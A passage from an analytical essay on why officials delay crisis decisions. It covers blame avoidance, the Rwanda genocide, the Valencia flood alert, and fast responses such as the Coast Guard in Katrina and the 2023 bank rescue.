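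So the premise about deterrence matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. The killers usually avoided large massacres where foreigners were watching. Ten peacekeepers and four observers helped protect several hundred people in a Kigali hotel, and about 25,000 Rwandans eventually gathered at UNAMIR's positions. Nobody seriously opposed the evacuation troops or the French. But militias sped up their killing when the RPF approached, and Kuperman argues that they held back near foreigners only to avoid provoking an intervention, so they would have had no reason to wait once one was coming.

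Both patterns may be true of different people. The organizers were committed to the killing from the start, but some local officials were not. The prefect of Butare, in the south, kept his area fairly calm until the government removed him on April 18. Tens of thousands died there within days. A clear sign in the first week that troops were coming might have strengthened officials like him.

Kuperman is probably right that 5,000 soldiers sent from another continent in mid-April would have come too late for most of the victims. But his airlift figures do not apply to the peacekeepers already in Rwanda. Keeping them there, and giving them ammunition and some of the evacuation troops, was the quickest way to protect more people. This would not have stopped the genocide, because government forces in Kigali greatly outnumbered the peacekeepers and the Bangladeshi contingent had stopped obeying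 orders. Kuperman also accepts that reinforcing UNAMIR months earlier, as Belgium had urged, might have prevented the genocide.

### Paralysis or choice

The Council's decision of April 21 looks deliberate. It had before it options to strengthen, reduce or withdraw UNAMIR. In his cable, Christopher argued that the UN should not leave peacekeepers in an untenable position. Richard Clarke, the White House official who did most to shape the cable, still defended the policy years later.

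Few senior officials had examined the choice to stay out, though. Power found that Clinton never gathered his top advisers to discuss the killings, that his national security adviser did not see the April 15 cable, and that officials never debated sending American troops. They treated staying out as settled and worked on the details.

Many of the people involved also thought inaction was right. Michael Barnett, a political scientist, worked on peacekeeping at the US mission to the UN, according to the Carnegie Council's *A Problem from Hell*. His book *Eyewitness to a Genocide* argues that people in New York came to see inaction as moral because another failed mission might destroy UN peacekeeping. Power describes the same belief in Washington. The argument is a serious one, but it weighed a possible harm to future missions against a massacre already under way.

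Governments failed to provide troops after May 17 partly by choice and partly because responsibility was diffused. Each of more than 180 governments could expect another to send troops, much as bystanders in a crowd expect someone else to help. But in the volunteer's dilemma, someone who is alone will act, and most of these governments would probably have sent no troops even if they had been certain that nobody else would. Authorizing the force two weeks earlier would therefore probably not have brought troops sooner.

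Paralysis did the most damage between January and early April 1994, when there was still time to reinforce UNAMIR. UN officials had a specific warning but did not pass it to the Council, which could have changed the mission's mandate. It is doubtful that the Council would have reinforced the mission, since its last resolution before the genocide, on April 5, again asked the Secretary-General to look for savings.

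## Fear of blame as a reason to wait

When Kofi Annan's office forbade Dallaire's planned raid in January 1994, officials there worried about what might follow if the peacekeepers used force. If the raid had failed, people could easily have traced the failure to the officials who approved it. The harm from waiting came three months later, by which time many governments had also had a chance to act.

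An official who acts usually leaves an order with their name on it. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile warning to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it. The employee lost his job and the agency's head resigned. The harm from waiting is usually spread over many people and has several causes, so nobody can name, for instance, the patients harmed by the FDA's caution over COVID-19 tests.

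### When a warning costs the official more than silence

Suppose an official hears that a river has a 20 percent chance of flooding a town tonight. An alert would cause 1 unit of harm through road accidents and lost business. A flood would cause 50 units of harm without an alert and 10 with one. If she sends an alert and no flood comes, she alone takes the blame, which she counts as 5. If she waits and the flood comes, she shares the blame with the weather service, the mayor and the river authority, and she counts her share as 15.

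| Choice | Average harm to the public | Average blame for the official |
|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 1 + 20% of 10 = 3 | 80% of 5 = 4 |
| Wait | 20% of 50 = 10 | 20% of 15 = 3 |

An alert benefits the public whenever the chance of a flood is above 2.5 percent, but sending one benefits the official only when the chance is above 25 percent. When the chance is between those figures, an official who thinks only of her own position will wait when she should send one.

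Either of two changes would make her send the alert at 20 percent. If she thought she would get more of the blame for a late warning, say 25 units, her expected blame for waiting would be 5 units. If people halved the blame for a false alarm, her expected blame for alerting would be only 2.

### How often officials choose the defensible option

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials avoid blame. They can manage appearances with excuses and careful timing, or delegate or share a decision so that someone else answers for it. They can also follow a fixed procedure, or avoid offering a service or advice that might go wrong. Sharing decisions and adding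 procedures tend to slow a response. Weaver and Hood relied on political cases, which show that blame avoidance happens but not how often.

Part of the explanation may be omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. In a 1991 experiment, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron asked participants to judge a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a dish containing something the opponent is allergic to, or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Most participants thought recommending the dish was worse, although the intention and the result were the same. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people in 2020 and found the bias again in judgments of both morality and blame.

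The evidence is weaker for what people choose to do themselves. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it but could itself kill. Most would accept the vaccine only if it killed well under nine in 10,000. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that this result came largely from how the researchers asked the question. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman put the average omission bias at just under half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error.

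For the 2019 article "C.Y.A.", Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager knows which option is best for the organization but picks another for self-protection. Eighty percent admitted that at least one of their ten most important decisions of the past year was defensive, and on average a quarter of those decisions were. People may underreport such behavior, so the true figures could be higher. But the survey covered ordinary management, and a defensive decision isn't always a slow one.

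Voters also give politicians little reason to prepare. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of later damage. The study is observational. Voters may not notice preparedness spending, but politicians would still have just as little to gain from it.

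### What emergency teams did when every option was bad

The psychologist Laurence Alison and his colleagues have also studied decision inertia by watching British emergency commanders in realistic exercises. In a 2012 study of simulated terrorist attacks, Claudia van den Heuvel, Alison and Jonathan Crego found that uncertainty and worry about accountability could lead commanders to delay or omit the actions required by a strategy of saving lives, even after the command team had chosen it.

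In the simulated airliner crash, teams stalled when they lacked clear goals or a deadline, which suggests that a senior commander can shorten the delay by stating which goal comes first and when the team must choose. The evidence is limited because the researchers observed a single large exercise and did not test the effect of deadlines by giving them to only some teams. The decisions with deadlines may also have been easier.

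### The Valencia flood alert

On October 29, 2024, floods killed 230 people in the Spanish region of Valencia. The regional government could warn every mobile phone in an area through the ES-Alert system, but it did not send a warning until 8:11 p.m. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports that the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, called the warning "notably late" and its content wrong.

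The region's flood plan made it fairly clear who was responsible for the decision. Emilio Argüeso, the regional secretary for emergencies, directed the response at lower alert levels. Once the government raised the level to 2 that afternoon, command passed to his superior, Salomé Pradas, the regional minister of justice and the interior. Jorge Suárez, the deputy director of emergencies, explained this to a parliamentary inquiry, and the lower house of Spain's parliament published the transcript (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). Most of the times below come from his testimony.

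| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| After 2 p.m. | The region moves to level 2 and asks for the army's emergency unit |
| About 5:10 p.m. | Pradas's coordination meeting begins |
| About 5:15 p.m. | Suárez suggests a mass message to people stranded on roofs in the town of Utiel |
| 5:38 p.m. | He suggests one for towns below the Forata dam, which may fail |
| 6:38 p.m. | Staff email an agreed text to the room that sends alerts |
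| 6:43 p.m. | The river authority emails a critical flow reading for the Poyo ravine |
| About 7 p.m. | The central government's delegate reports people drowning in Paiporta |
| 8:11 p.m. | The alert goes out |

The delegate, Pilar Bernabé, testified that she also asked Pradas at about 7 p.m. to send the alert, according to Diari València's *Congress Summons Bernabé and Emergencies Director Over DANA Storm*.

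The technology did not hold up the alert. Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case* reports a ruling in which the judge noted that a technician validated the alert in 2 minutes and 35 seconds. But Suárez told the inquiry that no technician would send a mass alert without authorization from the plan's director. Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert* reports another technician's testimony that Pradas had ordered staff to send nothing until she approved it.

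### What they waited for

Suárez's first draft, handwritten in his notebook, recommended that people move to high ground immediately. José Miguel Basset, the provincial fire chief, feared that this would cause a stampede. The version that staff emailed at 6:38 p.m. left out the advice about high ground and told people to stay at home and watch for further messages.

Senior officials then wanted to inform the mayors before the public, and they called a video meeting that no mayor managed to join. Pradas also doubted that the law allowed her to confine people to their homes. Suárez told her that he thought it did, but officials consulted the government's lawyers. The judge found that translating the alert into Valencian added to the delay. The coordination meeting stopped for about 45 minutes while the forecasts for the dam grew worse.

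José Manuel Cuenca, chief of staff to the regional president, Carlos Mazón, was also messaging Pradas. A deputy read some of the messages aloud in another session of the inquiry, according to Congreso de los Diputados. At 7:54 p.m. Cuenca asked her not to confine anyone and to stay calm. At 8:08 p.m., three minutes before the alert, he told her that confinement required a national state of alarm.

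Each reason for waiting protected someone from being accused of overreacting, whether by causing panic, bypassing the mayors or exceeding the law. This fits blame avoidance but doesn't prove it, because people may sincerely fear a stampede. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that the judge instead pointed to ignorance, listing the officials' failure to know their own powers among the errors she found. The legal doubt was also unnecessary, because Suárez's first draft only advised people to move to high ground, and giving advice doesn't require emergency powers.

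Poor information explains part of the delay. Emergency operators received 19,000 calls that day and could not sort them in time for the meeting. Suárez said that the dam had "hijacked" everyone's attention and that nobody present grasped how severe the flooding would be. Pradas's critics reply that the river authority sent 18 emails about the Poyo ravine between 4 and 6:45 p.m. One deputy put that figure to her in a session published by Congreso de los Diputados (2025). Suárez said that the last flow readings before the meeting had shown the water falling and that the next came only at 6:43 p.m. Poor information does not explain the delay after about 7 p.m., when Bernabé reported the drownings, because the alert still took more than an hour to go out.

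The number of lives an earlier alert would have saved is harder to estimate. The judge thinks that a message at 5:20 p.m. would have been "fully effective". But at that time Suárez was proposing to warn Utiel, and his next proposal concerned the towns below the dam. Many of the victims were elsewhere, in places such as Paiporta and Catarroja, so an alert would have helped them only if officials had sent it to the whole province. The 6:38 p.m. text could also have done harm. The judge considers its advice to stay at home wrong for people on ground floors and in garages, according to Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*. When asked whether a message sent when that text was ready would have saved lives, Suárez said he could not know.

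Others acted on the same forecasts much earlier. The University of Valencia canceled all its activities because of the weather warnings, Crónica Económica reports.

### How each official later described the duty

Pradas, the minister, told the court that she had no experience with emergencies and had relied on the technicians, according to Orain's *Negligence in DANA management?* (2025). Argüeso said he had not known what was happening. Suárez said that technicians advise and the plan's director decides. By these accounts, the minister and her experts were waiting for each other.

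According to Ara's *The fire chief during the DANA storm admits he raised doubts*, Basset admits raising doubts about the alert's wording but denies delaying it. Cuenca told the inquiry that the emergency had nothing to do with him, and Pradas later gave the court his messages. Pradas says she learned of the alert system only at 8 p.m., but the judge rejects this. In Congress, she blamed the weather agency and the river authority and said nothing she did had slowed the alert, according to Ara's *Salomé Pradas ignites the congressional commission on the DANA storm*.

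Mazón spent several hours that afternoon at lunch with a journalist. One deputy argued in Congress that regional law would have let Mazón take command. Mazón resigned in November 2025. The judge later asked the region's high court to investigate him for failing to coordinate his government, but the court refused on March 16, 2026, finding no evidence that he had broken the law (Spain in English's *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating 2024 floods* (2026)). In September prosecutors began studying whether he had given false testimony to Congress, according to El Plural's *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (2026).

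Pradas and Argüeso remain under investigation over the deaths, and the case has not reached trial. In October 2026 the judge wrote that there were "clear indications" that they could have prevented deaths in La Torre, an outlying district of the city of Valencia. By then the case file ran to 71 volumes and 690 statements (Pellicer Terol (2026), in *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos*), and the judge had extended the investigation to April 2027. The two suspects have also turned on each other, and Pradas now holds Argüeso responsible for calling the meeting and for the alert (Marco (2026), in *Se acabó la paz entre los imputados por la dana*).

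On November 12 it emerged that the judge was investigating the failed video meeting with the mayors. She declined to investigate the mayors because, in her view, they had no legal duty to protect the public in this emergency (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*).

### What blame is good for

People also punish inaction. In Valencia, the delay ended Mazón's presidency and left two officials facing a criminal case. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in a 2011 study of US counties that voters punished presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid. But this punishment comes long after the decision and may fall on someone else. At 6 p.m. on the day of the flood, officials could probably imagine complaints that they had caused panic more easily than a homicide investigation.

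Fear of blame can also prevent rash decisions. False alarms do harm, partly because people stop heeding warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false warnings. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. An official who worries about issuing a needless alert therefore has reasons beyond her own career.

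In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about how they decided, not only about the result. An inquiry that judges an official on what she knew when she made the decision comes closer to meeting these conditions than one that starts from the death toll.

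### Whether legal protection speeds decisions

Governments sometimes try to remove the fear of blame by law, as Congress did when it took on vaccine makers' liability for the 1976 swine flu program. Such protection can leave victims without compensation, and it gives careless people less reason to take care.

There seems to be no good study of whether protecting officials from lawsuits makes them decide faster in a crisis. The closest evidence comes from two studies in medicine, which measured spending rather than speed. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that state laws directly limiting malpractice liability cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5 to 9 percent, without a substantial rise in deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a saving of about 5 percent in US military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue. Legal protection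 therefore does change what professionals do, but these doctors responded by doing less, because the defensible choice in a hospital is often an extra test.

Research on drug overdoses comes closer to measuring delay. Many American states have laws that protect people from prosecution for drug possession if they call for help during an overdose. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 17 studies and found a pattern of fewer overdose deaths in states with these laws, though it described the evidence as limited. The callers are frightened bystanders with a simple decision to make, so the result may not apply to ministers.

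Immunity would not have settled Pradas's doubt about whether she had the power to act. The flood plan could have stated that its director may send safety advice at any time. That would have been a much smaller change than immunity, and the courts could still have punished negligence.

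## Crises that were decided quickly

Unlike Salomé Pradas, who was unsure whether the law let her act, Rear Admiral Robert Duncan knew he had the legal authority to act. He commanded the US Coast Guard on the Gulf Coast during Hurricane Katrina. When a senator asked whether he had needed authority from the Secretary of Homeland Security or the President to start preparing, Duncan said no, and added that his job would have been in jeopardy if he had not acted.

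### Rescuers in Katrina

The Coast Guard belonged to the same department as FEMA and saw the same forecasts of Hurricane Katrina. According to testimony in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Always Ready* (2006), Captain Frank Paskewich, who ran the Coast Guard's New Orleans sector, sent his first warning to shipping on Thursday, four days before landfall. Over the weekend, crews left 18 boat stations and moved boats and aircraft out of the storm's path, and Rear Admiral Robert Duncan, the district commander, asked for extra helicopters and ships. At 2:50 p.m. on Monday, a rescue swimmer reached a four-month-old baby, her mother and her grandmother in floodwater south of the city. The Pentagon ordered its first two helicopters to Louisiana four hours later.

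In all, the Coast Guard rescued or evacuated 33,544 people, about 9,400 of them hospital patients. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2006) put the number of people stranded at about 60,000.

Duncan needed no approvals because federal law lets the Coast Guard rescue people at any time, with or without a disaster declaration. His crews also practiced their hurricane plans several times a season and had already responded to five named storms that year. The day before landfall, Captain Bruce Jones, who commanded the New Orleans air station, told his crews to be ready to work for 72 hours without hearing from him, and they kept working when the storm destroyed radio antennas. A junior pilot on her way to inspect environmental damage noticed that the rescue helicopters could not reach hospitals by radio, so she used her plane as a radio relay.

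Duncan flew over New Orleans that Monday and saw massive flooding, but he could not tell whether a levee had broken. Officials in Washington spent all night on that question. Duncan didn't need the answer, because he would have sent the same helicopters either way.

The Coast Guard was much less effective where its work depended on others. By the second day every place where helicopters could set people down was full and short of food and water. Duncan began trying to reach Michael Brown, the head of FEMA, on Wednesday and got about 15 minutes with him on Thursday. He arrived ten minutes late for a second meeting that evening and found it had ended. Crews also flew survivors from Mississippi to hospitals that were already full, until Alabama sent its own staff to direct the flights.

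States that lent each other staff through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, a mutual aid agreement, acted quickly for similar reasons. Their laws had settled liability, pay and professional licenses beforehand, and each state had named the officials who could request or commit help. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the states filled more than 2,188 requests and sent about 68,000 people, most of them National Guard troops. But the affected state still had to request help. Louisiana could not handle all the requests, so FEMA had to step in, and the state turned down some offers because of the cost.

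### Closing American airspace

On September 11, 2001, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 a.m. Air traffic managers in New York closed their airspace two minutes after the second crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, made the national decisions. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, reconstructed those decisions from tapes and logs. It also reported that in the same hour the FAA failed to decide whether to ask for military help with United 93, the last of the four hijacked planes.

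| Time | Grounding aircraft | Military help for United 93 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:25 | The Command Center bans takeoffs nationwide while headquarters is still discussing it | |
| 9:34 | | Headquarters learns of the hijacking |
| 9:36 | | Cleveland controllers offer to call a nearby base; the Command Center says that people well above them must decide |
| 9:42 | Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, orders every aircraft to land | |
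| 9:49 | | The Command Center tells headquarters that somebody must decide within about ten minutes |
| 10:03 | | The plane crashes after passengers fight back; headquarters has not asked for help |

On September 11, 2001, Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 landed without incident. Nobody had ever given such an order, and it was Sliney's first day in the job. But his staff routinely stopped takeoffs at individual airports. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator at the time, told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that they made such decisions daily and that he thought they had the authority.

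The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* describes the chain of approvals required to request fighter jets. A controller had to tell a supervisor, who told managers, who told headquarters. A "hijack coordinator" there asked the Pentagon's command center, which sought approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense.

This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the fast cases, since the same organization faced both decisions on the same morning. The comparison is imperfect because sending fighters after an airliner, unlike grounding planes, was not an extension of the organization's daily work. A quick request for fighters also might not have helped, because at 10:10 a commander told the pilots over Washington that they had no clearance to shoot.

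People could also bypass the chain. During the first hijacking, Boston controllers telephoned the air defense staff directly. The general in charge told his subordinate to launch fighters and said "we'll get authorities later". The controllers' call gave the military nine minutes' notice, the most it received for any of the four planes.

Sliney himself hesitated when his authority was unclear. In 2004 he was managing air traffic around New York when an unidentified plane approached the city at 300 knots. The air defense staff asked whether he was requesting military intervention, and he didn't know whether he could. By the time he had an answer several minutes later, the plane had passed Manhattan. It turned out to be on a photography flight. His position, as well as his character, therefore probably contributed to his decisiveness in 2001.

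### South Korea's test rollout

In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a severe respiratory disease, infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. Testing was slow, and auditors recommended disciplining several officials, including Jeong Eun-kyeong, who by 2020 led the country's disease control agency. After the outbreak the government changed the law so that the drug safety ministry could authorize unapproved tests in an emergency at that agency's request.

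The agency also rehearsed for an outbreak on December 17, 2019, when about two dozen specialists worked through a scenario in which a family came home from China with an unknown pneumonia. South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on January 20. A week later, when the country had only four known cases, officials called representatives of about 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station, asked them for a test and promised quick approval. The ministry authorized the first company's test on February 4 and tests from three more companies by the end of the month.

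South Korea approved its first COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020, the same day the United States authorized the CDC's test. But South Korea had asked several manufacturers for tests at once, so one faulty kit could not have stopped its testing. Hospitals and private laboratories were already using the new tests when a large outbreak began in Daegu in mid-February.

Reuters reporters who compared South Korea and the United States in March 2020 noted that South Korea had taken a risk by vetting coronavirus tests quickly and checking their accuracy later. The approach succeeded there, but it worked badly for antibody tests in the United States.

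It is hard to say how much the new law contributed. The United States had an emergency authorization too, but there it *added* a step for hospital laboratories. South Korea also had a strong diagnostics industry and officials who remembered MERS.

### A bank rescue with many approvals

On Thursday, March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California and asked for about $100 billion more the next day. State regulators closed the bank on Friday and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC normally insures up to $250,000 per depositor, but more than 90 percent of the bank's deposits by value were above the limit. Many belonged to companies that had wages to pay.

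The FDIC must normally handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually means leaving large depositors with losses. A law of 1991 allows an exception if those losses would endanger the financial system. It requires:

1. a recommendation by two-thirds of the FDIC's board;
2. a recommendation by two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board;
3. a decision by the Treasury Secretary, who must first consult the President.

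By Sunday evening, both boards had voted unanimously, and Secretary Janet Yellen had consulted President Biden and approved the exception. At about 6:15 p.m., the agencies announced that every depositor would have access to their money on Monday. They made the same promise to depositors of Signature Bank, which New York regulators had closed that day.

This decision was quick even though it involved three formal approvals, a consultation and votes by 11 board members. The approvers could work in parallel, and all of them wanted to prevent further runs. They also knew the procedure, since the government had used the exception in 2008. Their deadline was the opening of Asian markets on Sunday evening. The FDIC, like the European Central Bank in 2012, could act without asking a legislature for money.

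Before the run, the Federal Reserve had been slow to deal with the same bank's problems. Its own review, which Vice Chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not acted forcefully enough on those they identified. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers, and no deadline had forced anyone to settle them.

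Whether the rescue was a good decision is a separate question. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated the cost of covering uninsured deposits at the two banks at $16.3 billion, which it recovered by charging other banks. Critics argue that large depositors now have less reason to care whether their bank is sound. The rescue probably prevented more runs, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

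### The swine flu program of 1976

In mid-February 1976, scientists identified a swine flu virus in soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. They feared it resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. CDC director David Sencer recommended mass vaccination on March 13, and on March 24 President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Congress supplied the money within about three weeks.

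Vaccination began on October 1. By then winter had ended in the southern hemisphere, and the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government stopped the program in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all. The pandemic did not occur, and the next administration dismissed Sencer.

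In their 1978 study of the program, *The Swine Flu Affair*, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg mainly criticized officials for treating two decisions as one. Manufacturers needed months to make the vaccine, so the government had to order it in the spring, but it could have waited until autumn to decide whether to inject anyone. Some experts had suggested storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. But Ford had already promised vaccination for everyone, and his officials had set no date for reviewing the evidence. The mayor below the dam avoids this mistake by sending for buses before she decides whether to evacuate.

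Fear of blame favored action in this case. Sencer argued in his memo that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. In 2006 he and a colleague, Donald Millar, still maintained that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That is a good argument for ordering the vaccine, but a weaker one for giving it to healthy people in October, when the vaccine carried a risk and seven months had passed without an outbreak.

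### What the fast decisions had in common

| | Coast Guard, 2005 | Airspace, 2001 | South Korean tests, 2020 | Bank depositors, 2023 | Swine flu, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | District commander | Command Center in practice | Disease control agency and drug ministry | Treasury Secretary | President |
| **Pre-delegated authority** | Yes | For ground stops; less clear for landing every plane | Yes, after MERS | Yes, shared by several bodies | No; Congress had to act |
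| **Rehearsal** | Several times a season | Smaller versions every day | A month before the first case | Real use in 2008 | Much smaller yearly flu campaigns |
| **Deadline** | Landfall | Minutes, as more attacks seemed likely | None fixed | Sunday evening | Autumn flu season |
| **Approvals** | None | None | One for each test | Three, plus a consultation | President, then Congress twice (money and liability) |
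| **Reversible** | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for later testing | Hardly | Production yes, injections no |
| **Likely blame** | The commander, for waiting | FAA managers, either way | The agency, for repeating MERS | Treasury and regulators, either way | Ford and Sencer, for waiting |

In the four more successful cases, officials already had most of the legal power they needed, had practiced something close to the task, and had reason to expect blame if they waited. Deadlines were common, although South Korean officials acted without a fixed one. Officials did not need a low number of approvals or a reversible decision, as the bank rescue shows.

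The swine flu program had someone in charge, a deadline and officials who feared being late. These helped produce a quick decision but did nothing to make it a good one. The program never required anyone to check whether the reasons for it still held. The airspace closure needed such a review less, because flights could resume and most of the harm from a mistake would have been a few days of lost travel.

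The effects of authority and practice are hard to separate, because organizations mostly rehearse what they have permission to do. The FAA's failure over United 93 and Sliney's hesitation in 2004 suggest that unclear authority causes delay by itself, but both cases also involved an unfamiliar task. The Federal Reserve supervised slowly but carried out the rescue quickly, which suggests that a deadline matters, but the danger was also far more obvious by the weekend of the rescue.

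Rehearsal alone is not enough. Officials had practiced for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans in a 2004 exercise called Hurricane Pam, but FEMA still had no finished plan for evacuating people after the storm. FEMA's task was harder than the Coast Guard's. Duncan noted that nobody argues about saving lives, and his Coast Guard crews did it every day, though never on such a scale. FEMA had to get other agencies to act, which the Coast Guard also struggled to do.

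People also remember fast decisions as tidier than they were. AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, credited the nationwide ground stop to FAA Administrator Jane Garvey, acting on a verbal order from Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta at 9:26. In AIN (2026), Steve Brown, another FAA official, recalled a video call with Vice President Cheney and Mineta in which his team was given the task of getting aircraft down. The 9/11 Commission found that the FAA didn't join the White House video conference until about 9:40, and it credited both the ground stop and the order to land aircraft to the Command Center. Belger's account partly reconciles these versions, since he said people at the Transportation Department were reaching the same conclusion at the same time. After Katrina, by contrast, few officials claimed to have been in charge of the evacuation.

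Explanations from the people who succeeded need similar caution. Captain Jones told the senators that leadership and culture matter more than plans. He may be right, but officers rarely credit their success to an easier task or a clearer statute. GAO also warned that it may be difficult to identify exactly why the Coast Guard did so well. No one has collected the cases in which a well-practiced official with clear authority acted at once and was wrong. Most were probably too small to prompt an inquiry, unlike the swine flu program, which reached 40 million people.

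## Reorganizations after a crisis and whether they worked

South Korea was able to test quickly for COVID-19 in 2020 partly because it had changed a law after the 2015 MERS outbreak. Governments often reorganize after a failure, but years may pass before a serious crisis tests the new arrangement. To judge a reorganization, it helps to ask what fault it addressed, what it changed, and what happened in the next crisis.

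### Moving FEMA into a larger department

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people in Washington thought that the agencies protecting the country were too scattered to work together. Congress merged 22 of them into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which opened in 2003. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was among them, although nobody had blamed it for the attacks. Its director had reported directly to the President and now reported to a Secretary whose main concern was terrorism.

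Katrina was the first catastrophe to test this arrangement. The House committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, notes that the President has the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as his professional adviser in a war, but during a disaster he had no regular access to anyone with similar experience. The Secretary was officially his disaster adviser but had many other duties. The committee thought that a disaster professional might have told the President to involve the military earlier. The extra layer between disaster professionals and the President did not slow the Coast Guard, however.

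Congress answered in October 2006 with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which dealt with the faults one by one.

| Fault in Katrina | What the act changed |
|---|---|
| The Secretary stood between FEMA's head and the President | FEMA's administrator became the President's principal adviser on emergency management |
| Michael Brown had come to FEMA without a background in disasters | The administrator must have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership |
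| Officials waited for formal requests | The law now says explicitly that the President may send life-saving aid without one |
| FEMA had too few people | DHS had to create a Surge Capacity Force, which lends FEMA staff from other agencies |
| DHS could take away FEMA's functions | The Secretary may not substantially reduce them |

The act also required FEMA to write a workforce plan, according to a GAO review of the law. It required strike teams at FEMA's ten regional offices but left FEMA inside DHS.

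### Hurricanes Sandy and Maria

Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey and New York on October 29, 2012. President Obama had signed emergency declarations the day before, and FEMA had already moved staff and supplies into the region. DHS then used the Surge Capacity Force for the first time, sending about 1,200 employees from its other agencies. FEMA's head was Craig Fugate, the Florida official who had sent aid to Mississippi on verbal requests after Katrina.

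A law passed at the end of 2011 made the dual-hat commander, which Governor Blanco had refused in 2005, the usual arrangement when National Guard and federal troops respond to a disaster together. During Sandy, New York and New Jersey both accepted one, and the dispute over command did not recur.

This response was much better than the one to Katrina, but it was also an easier test. New York and New Jersey still had working governments and most of their roads, and they have some of the largest emergency services in the country.

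Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, after Harvey had flooded Houston and Irma had crossed Florida. FEMA had the same legal powers as in 2012, and its administrator, Brock Long, had run Alabama's emergency agency, but the response was still slow. In a 2019 comparison of the three storms, Charley Willison and colleagues found that within nine days FEMA had given survivors nearly $100 million after Harvey, nearly $100 million after Irma, and about $6 million after Maria. The Pentagon took eight days to put a three-star general in charge of its effort on the island.

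Much of the trouble was with supplies and staff. FEMA had shipped out most of the stock in its Puerto Rico warehouse after Irma. GAO found that in October 2017, 54 percent of the agency's deployed staff were in jobs they were not fully qualified for. According to the DHS inspector general, FEMA lost track of about 38 percent of its shipments to the island, and those that arrived took an average of 69 days to reach their final destination. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after Hurricane Maria, though nobody knows how many of those deaths faster aid would have prevented.

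Puerto Rico is an island about 1,000 miles from the mainland, and its power grid was already failing, so any agency would have struggled. The two storms suggest that the 2006 act made it easier for FEMA to decide early, but a push system also depends on having enough supplies to send.

### Whether the Secretary's spending rule broke the law

In June 2025, Secretary Noem ordered that FEMA requests above $100,000 go to her for approval, which took three weeks on average. Her order raised the question of whether such a requirement violates the 2006 act, which Katrina's investigators had not foreseen. The relevant section of the US Code, *Preserving the Federal Emergency Management Agency*, forbids the Secretary to "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's authorities, responsibilities or functions, or its capability to perform them, unless a later act of Congress makes an exception.

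Minority staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee argued in March 2026 that the order did this. Under the existing procedure, FEMA approved projects above $1 million and notified DHS, Congress and the White House. Noem's approval was an additional step. Some parts of DHS apparently wrote contracts to avoid needing her approval, including one with the software company Palantir for $99,999.99.

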